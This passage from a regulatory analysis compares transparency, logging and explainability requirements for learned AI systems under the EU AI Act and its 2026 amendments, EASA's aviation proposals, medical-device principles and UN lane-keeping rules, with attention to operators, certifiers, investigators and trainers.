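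The certifier's requirement ensures only that the certifier sees a meaningful rate of dangerous proposals for each kind of traffic. It does not limit that rate, because a limit would concern performance. If the tool fails once in 1,000 conflicts of some kind, testing it on 3,000 such conflicts has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. When only 2 per cent of conflicts involve a descending aircraft, the developer would need 150,000 recorded conflicts to find 3,000 of that kind, and would probably have to add simulated ones.

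No formula shows whether a group of aircraft, such as those descending, needs its own category. The certifier should therefore ask controllers which traffic they find difficult before agreeing to the list of categories.

For the investigator's test, the testers could stage the three possible causes of the late instruction in the earlier example: hesitation, a covered message and a display fault. Even with 12 correct answers out of 12, the rate of missed causes in real cases could be as high as about one in five, at 95 per cent confidence. The records can't fully explain a hesitation. They can show that the message was visible for five and a half minutes, and an eye tracker could show whether the controller looked at it, but neither shows what the controller was thinking.

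## Which rules apply now, in aviation and in other safety-critical fields?

The five requirements for the conflict tool are not binding unless a legislator or an authority adopts them. As of December 2026, no EU law in force specifically requires the developer of such a tool to explain the tool's proposals. The EU's AI Act contains duties of this kind for high-risk systems, but they don't apply yet. When they do, they will apply to aviation only through aviation's own rules, which EASA is still drafting.

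| Document | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Law, not yet applicable | In force since 1 August 2024; duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends it | Law | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | 10 November 2025 |
| EASA's second proposal, for each aviation domain | Planned | Announced for 2026 |
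| EASA's concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | March 2024 |
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance | 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| US, UK and Canadian transparency principles for medical devices | Guidance | June 2024 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | Binding where countries apply it | In force since January 2021 |
| UN global regulation on automated driving | Proposal approved by a working party | Listed for 2026 |

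### Four articles of the AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system and places it on the market. Others fall on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. The Act's term "operator" means a provider, deployer, importer or distributor, rather than the person at the screen, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

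McDermid and colleagues, for example, trained networks that predict whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. If a company sold one of these networks as a medical device, it would probably count as high-risk, and four articles would set most of its transparency requirements.

| Article | Who gets the information | What the provider must supply | For the ventilator program |
|---|---|---|---|
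| 11 | Authorities and independent assessors | Technical documentation, including the system's general logic, main design choices and test results | Why the network uses age and gender, and how often it errs |
| 12 | Whoever monitors the system | Automatic logs of events throughout its life | Predictions and faults, with their times |
| 13 | The deployer | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks | Kinds of patient for whom the program is less accurate |
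| 14 | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard it and stop it | A way for the doctor to check a prediction and reject it |

Article 13 comes closest of the four to requiring explainability. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. But the instructions only have to describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". A provider could therefore argue that a system without this ability still complies, as long as the deployer, for example a hospital, can interpret the output by other means, such as published error rates.

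The hospital is the deployer, so Article 13 alone doesn't guarantee that the doctor learns anything. Article 14 covers the doctor, including awareness of the tendency to rely too much on automatic output. It applies "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no threshold, so two assessors could disagree about whether a given screen meets it.

Article 12's logging requirements offer little to an accident investigator. The purposes it lists are identifying risks and substantial changes, monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring its use, but not investigating accidents. It prescribes minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A provider of the ventilator program could comply without recording what the doctor saw. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is long enough to begin most investigations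 but not to finish them.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets affected people demand an explanation of some decisions. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, except critical infrastructure. It doesn't extend to a patient whose doctor used a high-risk medical device.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2027 for safety components of products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Official Journal published the amendments on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They entered into force on 27 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)), six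 days before the first original deadline.

The legislators cited delays to technical standards and national authorities as their reasons. Companies knew that their systems had to be "sufficiently transparent" but had no accepted means of showing compliance.

For buyers of such systems, the grace period may matter more than the delay. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. For example, if a company first sells a ventilator program in July 2028, a private hospital that buys an unchanged copy in 2032 would have no claim to the instructions that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. For learned systems, much will depend on whether retraining counts as a change of design, because it can alter a network's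 behaviour considerably without changing its structure.

The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or make a service more efficient have no safety function. Labelling the conflict tool "controller assistance" probably wouldn't exclude it, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people. The TAPAS planning tool is harder to classify, because it both cuts delays and keeps sectors from overloading.

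The amendments weakened Article 4, the Act's only general duty on training. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and now requires them to take measures to support its development. Advice from before July 2026, such as that of a flight school's head of training in Halldale, describes the stricter version.

### Why aviation has its own route

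The AI Act sorts existing product laws into two lists. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, which includes medical devices. For products covered by Section B, which includes civil aviation law, Osborne Clarke show that little applies beyond the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, a new article on testing in real conditions, and a group of articles that amend other laws. The uses listed in Annex III include road traffic but not air traffic. Articles 11 to 14 will therefore affect the conflict tool only if aviation rules adopt similar requirements.

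Article 108 of the EU's AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The European Parliament and Council say the Commission should do this with regard to aviation's technical features and without interfering with its existing system of certification and enforcement. This arrangement makes sense because aviation authorities already approve equipment before use, and a second approval under a general law could produce conflicting sets of evidence for the same network.

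The duty falls on the Commission, though, so a developer can't breach it. It is also weaker than what the same amendments require for machinery, which moved from Section A to Section B.

| | Aviation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do | Take the requirements "into account" | Ensure that its rules reflect the requirements |
| Deadline | None | The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |
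| Which requirements | Articles 8 to 15 | The same, plus quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents |

An industrial robot could thus have binding transparency rules before an air traffic control tool does. The last row matters for investigators because aviation rules have to consider Article 12, which requires logging to be built into a system, but don't have to consider Article 19, which sets how long the logs must be kept. EASA will have to set that period itself or leave it to existing recording rules.

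The 2024 version of Article 108 covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In 2026 the legislators added seven more provisions, which they described as a technical correction. According to the article titles in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), the additions concern air operations, aerodromes, air traffic controllers, and the training and testing of aircrew and controllers. If the Commission writes a rule on how controllers train with an AI safety component, it now has to consider Articles 8 to 15. Those articles are of little help for such a rule, since none of them gives a trainer a right to information.

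### One proposal made, another to come

EASA is responding to Article 108 through a rulemaking task, RMT.0742. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the task, divides it into four parts: a general framework, accepted methods and guidance to go with it, changes to the rules for the domains named in Article 108, and changes for other domains such as aerodromes.

Notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07 covers the general framework and deals with levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. The consultation lasted three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and closed in February 2026. The group that helped draft the notice included the FAA, Amazon, Boeing, Thales and CAE, a company that trains pilots and builds flight simulators, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

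EASA told Halldale that the proposal addresses transparency, uncertain outputs and behaviour outside the intended conditions. The specification on human-centred design covers what operators need to understand. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. The proposal reduces what anybody has to explain by limiting how critical a learned component may be and by forbidding learning in service. Because of that ban, an investigator would examine the same network that the certifier approved, or a documented update of it.

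Even a final version of this framework would probably impose no obligations by itself. EASA can issue specifications and accepted methods, but the accepted methods are not binding, as the glossary in 120magl's *Christmas Challenge* states. The Commission adopts the binding regulations. The second proposal would connect the framework to those regulations, and EASA's plan for the task lists 17 sets of rules to change, including those on air traffic management, ground equipment and controllers' licences.

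Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would come in 2026. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities' conference in September 2026 still presented NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and did not list a second one among the agency's recent work. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024) gives the end of 2027 as the completion date for the whole task. The Commission must then act on the result, so binding aviation rules look unlikely before 2028.

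The European Cockpit Association takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing people can't understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance, and that a system labelled "AI" needs at least as much control as any other. It is right about control, but excluding black boxes would rule out almost any neural network, even one with the kind of independent monitor that EASA's guidance accepts as protection.

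The concept papers have no legal force. Issue 03 is a consultation draft, and EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. An authority can make such guidance binding for a particular product through a "special condition", a requirement for a novel feature that existing rules don't cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has consulted on one for machine learning. Its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* builds on EASA's framework and lists limits to human understanding of a system's behaviour among the challenges. A special condition is the most realistic route to approval for a developer who can't wait until 2028.

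### Medical devices

In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator jointly published guiding principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define transparency as the degree to which a device's maker clearly communicates appropriate information to the relevant audiences. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic.

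The principles cover a wider range of audiences than any aviation document, including the professionals who use a device, the patients who receive care with it, and the people who decide whether to buy it. Under the principles, makers should also consider what each audience needs at each stage and tell users when an update changes the device. The principles are not binding. In January 2025 the US agency followed them with draft guidance on what companies should submit for approval. The draft includes an example of a "model card", a short standard summary of what a model is for and how well it works.

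Europe has less detailed principles but more legal requirements. EU rules already require a device's instructions to state any special training that its users need. From August 2028 the ventilator program will also have to satisfy Articles 11 to 14, unless the Commission limits specific duties because it finds that medical device law already protects patients equally well. The 2026 amendments allow such limits, and the Commission has to define the cases by 2 August 2027.

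### Cars that keep their own lane

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer and brake for themselves on motorways until they ask the driver to take over. In the countries that apply it, a manufacturer must meet it to get approval, whether or not the system contains a learned model.

Under the regulation's main provision for the driver, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts to stop by itself. After a severe failure, it may start stopping immediately. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. A conflict tool at EASA level 3A would need a similar minimum time, which an inspector could test with a stopwatch.

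For investigators, the car must record each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or fails severely. Each entry includes the time and, where relevant, the reason, such as the driver grabbing the wheel. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running, a requirement missing from EASA's list for investigators. From the record, an investigator can establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the system steered as it did or how a learned model interpreted the road.

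The responsible working party has amended and approved a proposal for a broader rule, a global UN regulation on automated driving systems, according to the entry for CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025), a paper from car-industry associations on the proposal's statement about artificial intelligence. Countries must write a global regulation of this type into their own law before it binds manufacturers.

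Shipping is at an earlier stage. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) is a guidance note from a classification society, one of the private bodies that inspect ships against technical rules.

### Limits first, reasons second, trainers last

The table compares what each field offers four actors. The aviation row describes a proposal.

| Field | Operator | Certifier | Investigator | Trainer |
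|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the EU, from August 2028 | Can interpret and reject outputs | Technical documentation | Event logs | A statement of any special training users need |
| Automated lane keeping, now | Normally at least 10 seconds' warning | Safety documentation and tests | Timed events and software version | Nothing |
| Aviation under NPA 2025-07 | Operational explainability | Evidence from learning assurance | Traceable records | Nothing specific |

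The rules all require someone to document what a system is for, how well it works and where its limits are. Their requirements for explaining individual outputs are much weaker. The AI Act requires such information "where applicable", the medical principles include a device's logic "when available", and the lane-keeping rule doesn't require an explanation of why the car steered. EASA's guidance goes furthest, with explanations for operators from level 1B upwards. The other regulators are probably right to put documentation first, because explanations of neural networks are unreliable and helped controllers little in experiments. A false statement of a tool's limits is also easier to expose than a false explanation, because anyone with enough traffic data can test the stated limits.

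Under these rules, passengers get almost no information, and trainers get little more. Most of the documents treat training as something a deployer must arrange. The AI Act requires hospitals and other deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, and it lists training for deployers as one way a provider can reduce risk. A hospital could meet its duty with a one-day course whose instructor has seen only the manual. No provision requires the developer to share recorded failures with trainers or tell them which lessons a new version has made obsolete.

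The gap may persist because nobody checks for it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) observes that neither NPA 2025-07 nor the draft industry standard contains a criterion for whether a document that governs an AI system is structurally complete. A simple check would be to list the actors and the decisions each one makes, then look for the provision that supplies the information for each decision. This check would show that no provision supplies the trainer's information.

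EASA can still fill this gap for controllers. Its plan for RMT.0742 lists training organisations as affected parties and the controller licensing rules as rules to change. Since July 2026, the basic aviation law has also linked AI requirements to controller training. The second proposal could therefore include a duty to trainers like the one suggested for the conflict tool.
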